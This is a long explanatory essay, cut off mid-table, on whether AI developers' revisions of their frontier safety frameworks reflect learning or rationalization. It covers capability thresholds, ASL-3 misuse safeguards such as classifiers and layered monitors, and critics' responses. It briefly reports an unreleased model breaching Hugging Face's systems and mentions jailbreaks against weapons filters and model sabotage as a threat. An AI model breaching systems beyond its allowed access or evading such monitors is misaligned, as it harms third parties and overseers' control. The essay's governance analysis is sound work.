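# Telling Genuine Learning from Rationalization in AI Developers' Accounts of Their Safety Frameworks

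## The first safety frameworks and what their authors said they learned

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of frontier AI models, those among the most capable of their day, sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required them to do so. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, that four more joined them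 later, and that twelve had published one by December 2025.

All three of the early developers have since revised their frameworks. They explained the larger revisions by saying that they had run the policy for a while and were changing it based on what they had learned. A developer's own account of what it learned from running its framework is a retrospective. Retrospectives are hard to judge from outside because a company that simply wanted different rules could publish much the same words as one that had learned from experience.

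### One threshold, from test to safeguard

All three companies worried from early on that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and their policies are easiest to understand through that danger. One example is Anthropic's rule in version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026.

The rule starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic called this one CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As METR quotes the definition, a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons program of a moderately resourced state.

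A developer can't measure "significantly help" directly, so it has to rely on proxies. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the main kinds. Question-and-answer sets are quick and inexpensive, but the scores may be weak evidence of real-world risk. Trials with human subjects come closer. Some people attempt a task with the model's help, others with only a search engine, and the testers compare the results. These trials take a long time, and their results mean little without enough participants and a sound expert baseline. Specialists can also probe a model freely and read the transcripts, which is less rigorous but catches things nobody thought to test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic combined several methods. It ran trials with novices, checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it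 on LAB-Bench, an open-source benchmark.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Developers call this effort elicitation. They prompt the model in different ways or train it further, to imitate what a capable attacker could do after stealing it. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that this process has no natural stopping point, because there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

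The original policy put the burden of proof on the developer when results were unclear. Anthropic committed to showing that the dangerous capability was absent or, failing that, to acting as though it were present. As written, this is a demanding rule, and much of the later argument is about how it worked once doubt became normal.

Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards against misuse, theft of the model, or harmful action by the model itself. Anthropic grouped them into graded sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and CBRN-3 required ASL-3. One half of ASL-3 governs how people use the model. Anthropic (2026) still carries its October 2024 plan for this half on its policy page, expressly as a nonbinding description. The plan has four layers. Vetting determines who may use the model with lighter restrictions, for purposes such as safety testing. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems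 trained to spot dangerous content, check requests and answers as they pass. A slower monitor reviews the traffic afterwards, using a cheap model for the first scan and a stronger one to examine whatever looks suspicious. The last layer finds and patches new "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions.

The other half is meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, from thieves without state backing. Anthropic judged that its greatest exposure was a compromised employee device, so it concentrated on access controls that give staff temporary access to the weights and require more than one person to approve it. By May 2024, about 8 percent of its employees worked on security or related work. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, said it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

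OpenAI and Google DeepMind both built their frameworks around capability thresholds, but the details differ. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model must have safeguards before public release, and a Critical model must have them during development as well. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes "early warning evaluations", tests meant to alert the company when a model is approaching a level, so that it has time to prepare.

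### Rules fixed in advance, and room to decide

The bioweapons rule is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a threshold, named safeguards will be in place before work continues. The promise is valuable because the developer makes it before knowing which model will reach the threshold or how damaging a delay would be. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024, explaining that it had tried to fix in advance which test results would indicate intolerable risk because clear commitments make it harder for production pressure to erode standards. It accepted that this approach might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds".

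Discretion leaves the developer free to decide each case as it arises, without a rule fixed in advance. All three frameworks have always left some room for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the safeguards for a High model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders, reviews whether they do and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The condition that triggers this commitment is fairly firm, but what the commitment requires depends on what a few people consider sufficient. Dragan and colleagues likewise wrote in 2024 that Google DeepMind's response to a warning should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks. Even Anthropic, whose first policy was probably the most rule-like of the three, said within a year that it wanted binding commitments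 "where possible" along with some freedom for new situations. It suggested fixing the goal (such as keeping non-state thieves out), leaving the detailed controls open, and having disinterested experts and the board attest that the result was good enough.

Developers have decent reasons to want discretion. A rule written for a technology that does not exist yet may require the wrong thing, and a company that follows it to the letter then wastes effort it could have spent on a real danger. The disadvantage is mostly for outsiders, who can check whether a developer did a specific thing it promised but have much less to check if it only promised to use good judgment. A revision can make commitments more specific or leave more to judgment, and a developer can describe either change as a lesson.

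### Learning and rationalization

For these documents, learning means changing a policy because of evidence or experience that would have persuaded the developer even if the conclusion had been unwelcome. Rationalization means giving a reason for a change the developer wanted on other grounds.

Genuine learning and rationalization can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer finds that its biology test is too easy, because models that give a novice no real help are passing it. The company replaces it with a harder test, and fewer models trigger the expensive safeguards. The finding may be correct. But suppose the same staff had found instead that the test was missing models that do help novices. If the company would have fixed that fault just as promptly, it was learning. If it would have asked for another six months of study, it made the first change because it was convenient, even if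 the finding happened to be true.

Developers can rationalize without lying. They may believe the reason they give, and it may even be true, so checking its accuracy does not show whether they learned or rationalized. The difference is in how the developer would have behaved in a situation that did not occur, which no outsider can observe. A single revision may also contain both learning and rationalization, since many people write these policies and they do not all want the same thing.

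The distinction matters in practice, partly because it affects how much to trust a developer's remaining commitments. If a developer dropped a commitment because experience showed it to be misconceived, the revised framework is better informed than the old one and deserves at least as much trust. If the developer dropped it because it had become inconvenient, they will probably drop the next one that becomes inconvenient too.

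The distinction also matters for law, because legislators have borrowed from these policies. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as rules that now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. A lawmaker drafting the next statute will read what the companies say about which commitments proved workable. Suppose a company reports that precise thresholds, set years ahead, did not work. A lawmaker who takes this as learning has a reason to keep such thresholds out of the statute, while one who takes it as rationalization has something closer to a reason to include them, since it suggests that companies will not hold to demanding rules they are free to rewrite. Other developers face a milder version of the problem, because Anthropic has said that it shares its experience partly so that they can build on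 it.

### Versions and dates

Anthropic keeps a running log of its policy's versions, and Google DeepMind keeps only a list. Readers have to work out the order of OpenAI's versions from its separate publications.

| Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 |
| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 |
| | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 |
| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
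| | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 |
| | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 |
| | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 |
| | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | First version | December 2023 |
| | Version 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| | Rewrite | Announced August 18, 2026; apparently unpublished as of early December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 |
| | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 |
| | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 |
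| | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |

The version numbers roughly indicate the size of each change. Anthropic presented 2.1 and 2.2 as minor and 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite". It released 3.1 to clarify wording that readers had questioned within weeks of the rewrite. Version 3.3 was the latest as of mid-2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists changes to the policy since the previous report, which affected two of the thresholds and several rules for writing, redacting and reviewing the reports.

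OpenAI has announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework but does not seem to have finished it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two events from that summer. One of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, and there was preliminary evidence that another, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would change the document accordingly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was in progress and that most of the existing text dated from 2023, even though OpenAI had released Version 2 only sixteen months earlier.

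In the meantime, OpenAI kept using the old framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity under that framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it set out early guidelines for the safety evidence it thinks developers should assemble before continuing a frontier training run. It said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may or may not be the promised rewrite.

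Two similarly named documents are easy to confuse with the ones in the table. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework serves a similar purpose. Both documents exist to satisfy regulators, and neither replaces its company's voluntary policy.

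### The retrospectives

The developers' accounts of what they learned are scattered over several kinds of text:

- Anthropic's "Reflections" of May 2024 is a free-standing company post, written eight months into the first policy, about what its teams had run into while putting the policy into practice.
- Anthropic's "Learning from Experience" note of October 2024 is a short self-audit that accompanied version 2.0 and listed four ways in which the company had fallen short of its own rules.
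- Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0, from February 2026, is a company post that goes back over what the original policy was supposed to achieve, says which hopes came true and which did not, and explains the rewrite on that basis.
- Holden Karnofsky's essay of the same day is a personal piece by an Anthropic employee, who gives his own view of the revision in his own name.
- OpenAI's posts of April 2025 and August 2026 are announcements, mostly taken up with what the company is changing.
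- Google DeepMind's posts are announcements as well, and the first of them, from May 2024, came out before the company had any experience of the framework to report.

These texts differ greatly in how closely they examine past experience. In the "Reflections", Anthropic went team by team through testing, safeguards and internal oversight, and in the October 2024 note it admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late. OpenAI's post of April 2025 has a single general sentence on the subject, in which the company says it has "learned a great deal" from its testing, from outside experts and from "lessons from the field". It does not say there which lesson led to which change. Any comparison is uneven because Anthropic has published far more, which gives readers more to credit and more to criticize. A company that explains little should not be judged more favorably merely because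 it gave critics little to quote.

The intended readers also matter, because Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting on themselves to governments and rivals as much as they were taking stock. Anthropic published the "Reflections" ahead of the Seoul summit and said it was eager to see more companies adopt frameworks of their own. OpenAI (2025) first announced a coming revision in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where it cited a year of "real-world testing, expert feedback, and emerging research".

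Before every revision, the developer had said that it expected its framework to change. In May 2024 Anthropic wrote that it expected to learn a great deal from putting its policy into operation and that it was already preparing an updated version. That same month Dragan and colleagues called Google DeepMind's framework "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve significantly"; the company did not plan to have it fully working until early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have each called their framework a "living document". All twelve policies that METR compared include provisions for updating. A developer that meant to learn from experience would have given this kind of notice, but so would one that wanted to keep its options open, so a change to a framework is not by itself evidence of either intention.

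## The case that the revisions record real learning

Advance notice of change is consistent with both learning and rationalization, so a defender of the revisions has to point to something the developer found out. The most detailed attempt is Karnofsky's essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, joined full time in January 2025, and started pushing for the rewrite the next month. He led the drafting of version 3.0, so he is defending his own work, though he also did much of the earlier work he criticizes.

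Karnofsky writes that the rewrite was mainly about "learning from design flaws and making improvements", and did not come from a belief that current models had become catastrophically dangerous or a sudden discovery that governments were unlikely to regulate. Anthropic's announcement differs slightly, naming the anti-regulatory political climate as a cause alongside ambiguous thresholds and requirements that no company could meet alone. In a footnote, he explains that people at Anthropic had understood the policy's purpose differently from the start, and so now tell different stories about what changed. He believes both accounts are honest. They give different weight to experience, though, because the hostile political climate would have existed even if the policy had been well designed.

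Karnofsky says the policies had three purposes: to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal. His argument depends on this account of the purposes, because he judges the old policy by how well it served them.

### Thresholds that settled nothing

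Under the 2023 design, when a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would put the safeguards in place, then take its evidence to governments and other developers and ask them to act too. Anthropic hoped that by the time models reached the highest thresholds, the world would see the dangers clearly and governments would help with safeguards that one company could not manage.

In biology, by contrast, Claude models came to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Better evidence takes so long to gather that stronger models are available before a study ends. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case for low risk. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months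 later, after one large trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The precautionary part of the old rule worked here, but the public part failed because "we can't rule it out" is a weak basis for asking a government to restrain a whole industry. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to convince everyone else.

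The thresholds for AI research had the same problem. One, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 and the threshold above it with a single threshold at about the level of the higher one. The new threshold covers a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

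That did not end the ambiguity. In April Anthropic had to clarify that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, a document of test results dated one day earlier, Anthropic had placed that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But if a company can meet the threshold before any of its models does, the threshold is hardly the clear public signal that the 2023 design required.

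This later confusion supports Karnofsky's account. If Anthropic had exaggerated the ambiguity to escape the old requirements, it would have had much less reason to keep reporting ambiguity once those requirements were gone.

But ambiguity alone does not justify looser rules. One reader replied to the essay that if nobody can measure the risk well enough, no company can know it is acting safely. The reader also argued that dropping the red lines is a strange response to being unable to see them. Karnofsky also needs a reason to think the old requirements were doing harm.

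### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky's reason concerns the staff who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had never spelled out the higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally took them to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, which security specialists already considered extremely hard. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar to a pause. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities in that time.

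Everyone involved therefore knew the consequences of finding a model "over the threshold." Karnofsky writes that such a finding could have been extremely damaging to the company while doing the public little discernible good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wishes the pressure had not been there.

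The grey zone makes the pressure more dangerous, because an assessor who wants a particular answer no longer has to contradict clear evidence to reach it. When the evidence is mixed, a slight preference for the more convenient answer may be enough to decide the matter, and nobody can point to a mistake afterwards.

Karnofsky claims that a pause by one company would do little good because, he thinks, some developers close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. The company that paused would have no decisive evidence to show, so it would look alarmist, and its rivals might even find it easier to raise money. He also suggests that a company in the lead is better placed to propose a general slowdown than one that has dropped out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a shorter version of this argument, in which the developers with the weakest protections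 set the pace once the careful ones stop. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and he has written a private document about what those might be. But he objects to promising one in advance, particularly a pause that would begin when a company first comes to believe that its own models are dangerous. He now expects the company to reach that belief well before it can convince anyone else.

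The same reader thought the admission of pressure counted against Anthropic. The reader argued that if staff felt pushed to understate risk, that casts doubt on the company's ability to govern itself, and that removing the consequences of an honest answer doesn't resolve the conflict between safety and commercial success. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit being wrong, and that executives had not imposed it. This narrows his admission but doesn't fully answer the objection. A smaller penalty for candor should reduce distortion, but some will remain because an assessor at Anthropic still knows that a finding of high risk would embarrass the company and might drive away customers.

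Even so, Anthropic's admission of pressure to call models safe is probably the best evidence in the essay that somebody learned something. Someone looking for a respectable excuse to loosen the rules could have cited only the ambiguous thresholds and the competition. The admission invites doubts about every earlier finding that a Claude model fell below a threshold, which does nothing to help Anthropic.

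Anthropic could have relieved its staff by giving the decision to somebody else instead of loosening the requirement. Version 3.0 takes a small step in that direction by requiring an outside review of the company's risk assessment, but only if the assessment covers a model past the new AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. Karnofsky says that outside review is still an experiment, that suitable reviewers without ties to Anthropic are hard to find, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do damage the company would struggle to undo. He would ideally have had the requirement begin somewhat earlier, and says the drafters set it where they did partly because they ran out of time.

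### Which goals got work done

The next part of the argument compares three goals that Anthropic set itself, and asks which of them worked as a forcing function.

The policy's success has been in blocking misuse. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not be as resistant to weapons-related jailbreaks as they are now without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the company's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the policy created a need for them. Most of the work was less glamorous. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities, but a published goal backed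 by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

How much protection this provided is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky also posted the essay, guessed that getting past any model's restrictions would take about ten hours, which would be a minor nuisance to anyone seriously building a weapon. A member of a team that had publicized one such jailbreak conceded that it involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 filters were not meant to cover. The team's later jailbreak involving biological weapons took closer to 40 hours, and a patch followed. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. He claims only that the policy got a company to finish something it would otherwise have left half done.

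The security half of ASL-3 had mixed results because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even a sophisticated technical employee with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky suspects Anthropic would have met this easier standard even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how much data can leave its systems at once. He thinks that measure was a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

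Anthropic settled the disagreement in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The policy had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but an amended footnote now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The policy's changelog gives a sensible reason, which is that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to that. Still, the company adopted the easier reading just as the standard was about to apply, which makes the change harder to credit to learning.

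Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared for ASL-4, where the goals were "daunting and abstract". Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon.

He concludes that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running a 5K, where trying for a personal record produces a faster time than trying for a world record. The goal also has to be worth reaching, because a company can spend much effort on an impressive result that does little for safety. The original policy based its goals on what would make the risk low, and he admits he supported this. He had assumed that companies would object to anything they could not do, that some goals might prove easier than they looked, and that people would "figure something out" about the rest.

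Anthropic had run into a smaller problem of this sort in 2024. Its first policy required a full round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. The company found that this schedule led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The rule was meant to improve safety work but had started to displace some of it, and staff could only have discovered that by trying to follow it.

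The comparison of the three goals is some evidence for the conclusion, but it isn't enough on its own. Unlike the ASL-3 misuse goal, ASL-4 was barely defined, and it was also far harder to meet. People may have been unable to organize around it because nobody had told them what to build. Anthropic could have fixed that, but in March 2025 it instead dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. Anthropic says it could have written ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It does not discuss the option of defining them properly and reporting how far short it fell.

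It is similarly hard to explain why the misuse goal succeeded. Karnofsky thinks most of its force came from staff knowing that the company had declared the goal publicly and that leadership cared about it. But the safeguards were also a condition of releasing the models. Because both pressures were present, this success doesn't show how well public goals work when missing one no longer delays a launch.

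### Separate homes for plans and for risk

Karnofsky concludes that a company should set its goals according to what it can do, and report the risk separately. He thinks the old list of thresholds and safeguards had too many purposes: it was advice to the world, a public assessment of risk, and one company's work plan. Version 3.0 gives each purpose its own document or section.

The advice appears in a table that sets Anthropic's own plans beside what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In simplified form:

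| Capability threshold | Anthropic's plan, whatever rivals do | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Significant help with novel weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, which would probably require security against state-level thieves |
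| Opportunities for a model to sabotage AI development or other sensitive work | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automation or dramatic acceleration of top research teams | Pursue listed security, monitoring and alignment goals, with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

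The work plan is now a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The company says it will try not to lower goals simply because it failed to reach them. One early goal was to develop an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set this goal with "moderate confidence" of success. Karnofsky says the drafters asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was feasible and in what circumstances they might regret having set it.

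Risk Reports, due every three to six months, replace the old requirement that Anthropic prove it had met a standard. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest when it is free to report any level of risk. Where the old policy required a yes or a no, Anthropic's August 2026 report grades claims about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend) with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

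Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. This structure has lasted through at least *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026.

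### What Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky accepts some of the blame for the original design. METR's 2023 proposal included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, and he thinks its wording relied too heavily on capability tests and made too little allowance for the grey zone. He says he also overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until it was proven safe.

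Karnofsky also concedes that many people believed Anthropic had bound itself to stop under certain conditions, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The company could always revise the policy, but its wording encouraged the belief. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Karnofsky did not deny that these conversations took place, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

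His last large concession is that a threat of embarrassment and poor performance reviews is a weaker incentive than a threat to stop training. He calls it "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will push the company as hard as the old commitments did, but he is fairly optimistic because he thinks specific goals will make up for some of the lost pressure. He also admits that nothing in the text requires a Roadmap or a Risk Report to be any good. For that, he is relying on committed staff and on outsiders comparing what different companies publish.

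### Judging a change on its merits

Karnofsky also wants critics to ask whether each revision is good, without presuming that a loosened commitment is a bad sign. He would like some friction in changing policies, though less than he met in the year it took to get version 3.0 through. He writes that it should be hard to change policies for bad reasons, but "not hard to change all policies for any reason".

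If people treat every retreat from an ambitious promise as dishonorable, companies will learn to promise less at the start. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected this reaction. A strong presumption against loosening a framework would also preserve its mistakes along with the rules worth keeping.

Outsiders can judge only some of Anthropic's reasons for the revisions on their merits. Anyone can assess the claim that one careful company achieves little by pausing alone, because it rests on public facts and ordinary reasoning. Very few people can check what preparing for ASL-4 was like, how much pressure assessors were under, or how much the old policy distorted priorities. On those matters the public has to rely on Anthropic's account, and the company's motive affects how far that account can be trusted.

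A reporter's motives can greatly weaken a report as evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that a rule was workable or unworkable. A neutral reporter would call it unworkable nine times in ten when it was, and one time in ten when it wasn't. After hearing that report, the outsider should be 90 percent confident that the rule was unworkable. Now suppose the reporter wants to be rid of the rule, and would call it unworkable six times in ten, rather than one, when it was workable. The same report should then raise the outsider's confidence only from 50 to 60 percent.

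Motives can be mixed. One commenter complained that a long discussion of the essay had overlooked the money that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stands to gain from the company's stock market listing. His reputation was also tied to the original policy, which would have given him a reason to defend it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the wider suspicion in October 2026 by listing safety measures that had cost the company money, including its strict filters on biology. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes him as defending the policy changes themselves as necessary for flexibility. Having spent money on other safety measures is some reason to trust a company's word. It is weaker evidence about this report, because a company can sincerely care about bioweapons and still welcome the removal of a rule that might have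 stopped it from training models.

Besides the evidence, there is another reason for a presumption against loosening. If a company reconsiders an if-then commitment on its merits when it starts to hurt, it will do roughly what it would have done without one. A commenter on the essay compared this to nuclear deterrence, where retaliation looks pointless after an attack, and the commitment to retaliate is useful only if the other side believes it beforehand. Karnofsky would answer that he never saw these policies as that kind of device, but many of the people who relied on Anthropic's policy did.

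Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, came close to doing what Karnofsky asks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they report that their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because the company had dropped its commitment to pause, but that it became more favorable after they studied the policy closely. They compare what Anthropic did with two alternatives. It could have honored the commitment and fallen behind, or it could have kept the commitment and used its escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly, explain why and add new reporting. They stress that it left its existing safeguards in place and weakened only what it had promised for the future.

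Their approval has limits. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had never thought it likely to pause. They say people who lost trust in its promises have understandable reasons. They also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation, so the lessons it described do not account for every change it made.

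Williams and Freund also suggest commitments that would have been a relatively small burden on the company, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Karnofsky's case against unachievable promises doesn't apply to either. They write that Anthropic currently sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

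## The case that the lessons were chosen to justify more freedom

The best-known critics of version 3.0 agree with much of what Karnofsky says. Habryka thinks that the old policy was "obviously unworkable", that Anthropic should never have published it, and that the company was right to abandon it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique from April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for saying openly that it would not keep its promises. He adds that almost nobody wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would.

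Critics think Anthropic made promises it was never likely to keep, benefited when people believed the promises, and found reasons for flexibility around the time keeping them became burdensome. This criticism could be right even if every lesson Anthropic reports is true.

### Promises that become expensive

If a developer can reopen an if-then commitment whenever it becomes burdensome, outsiders still have to rely on its leaders' judgment. Mowshowitz thinks this is now true of Anthropic, which he says has "no commitments, only statements of intent".

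Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, but Habryka thinks this is a poor excuse. He imagines a website owner who assures a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private messages. A week later, the owner rewrites the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and sends the messages to strangers. The owner has complied with the policy, but the user still has good reason to feel cheated.

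Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to this kind of criticism that the company was trying to work out which firm commitments would do the most good. He wrote that it had wrongly expected a better environment for policy and coordination. He thinks the new commitments still matter somewhat, especially the promise of risk reporting that third parties can verify. Habryka answered that nobody can find the best firm commitment by making several and replacing the ones that don't work out, because commitments that can be replaced this way are not firm. Bowman is right that outsiders can catch a company failing to publish a report. But publishing a report requires a company to give up far less than pausing does, so keeping the new promises will reveal less about what it would sacrifice for safety.

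Another dispute is over how much change people should have expected. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader using the name aysja called it misleading to present the rewrite as the normal development of a living document. People expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, aysja wrote, but not to remove the if-then structure that many saw as the whole point. Karnofsky replied that other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy if only its details could change. That is a fair account of his own expectations, but he was not at Anthropic when it adopted the policy, and the public had to rely on what the company had written.

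Some of Anthropic's earlier writing supports the critics. In a May 2024 post, Anthropic praised clear commitments as a guard against production pressure. It also expected commercial pressure on the industry to increase, and hoped that regulation would eventually replace voluntary promises. Five months later, version 2.0 of its policy dropped the requirement for prespecified tests. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains that such tests could miss new dangers or be too conservative, and that the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. One reader thought this was a step backward. Under the first policy, a test result could trigger the response, for example if a model passed half of a set of autonomy tasks. The new trigger depended on an internal process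 that the document mostly did not describe.

Anthropic reasonably answered that very specific requirements would not last in such a young field, and a test that no longer measures anything dangerous protects nobody. Still, if commercial pressure is the problem, a company that replaces a number with its own judgment needs another protection against that pressure. Version 2.0 added criticism by internal teams and comments from outside experts, but it left the final decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

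### Eight days in May 2025

The ASL-3 security change is the best-documented case of a rule that changed just before it took effect. The standard listed the thieves Anthropic had to stop, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. A footnote explained how far the protection against employees had to go. The footnote was short in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied from March 31, 2025. Anthropic rewrote it in version 2.2 on May 14.

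| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls must do | "mitigate most insider risk" | "mitigate basic insider risk" |
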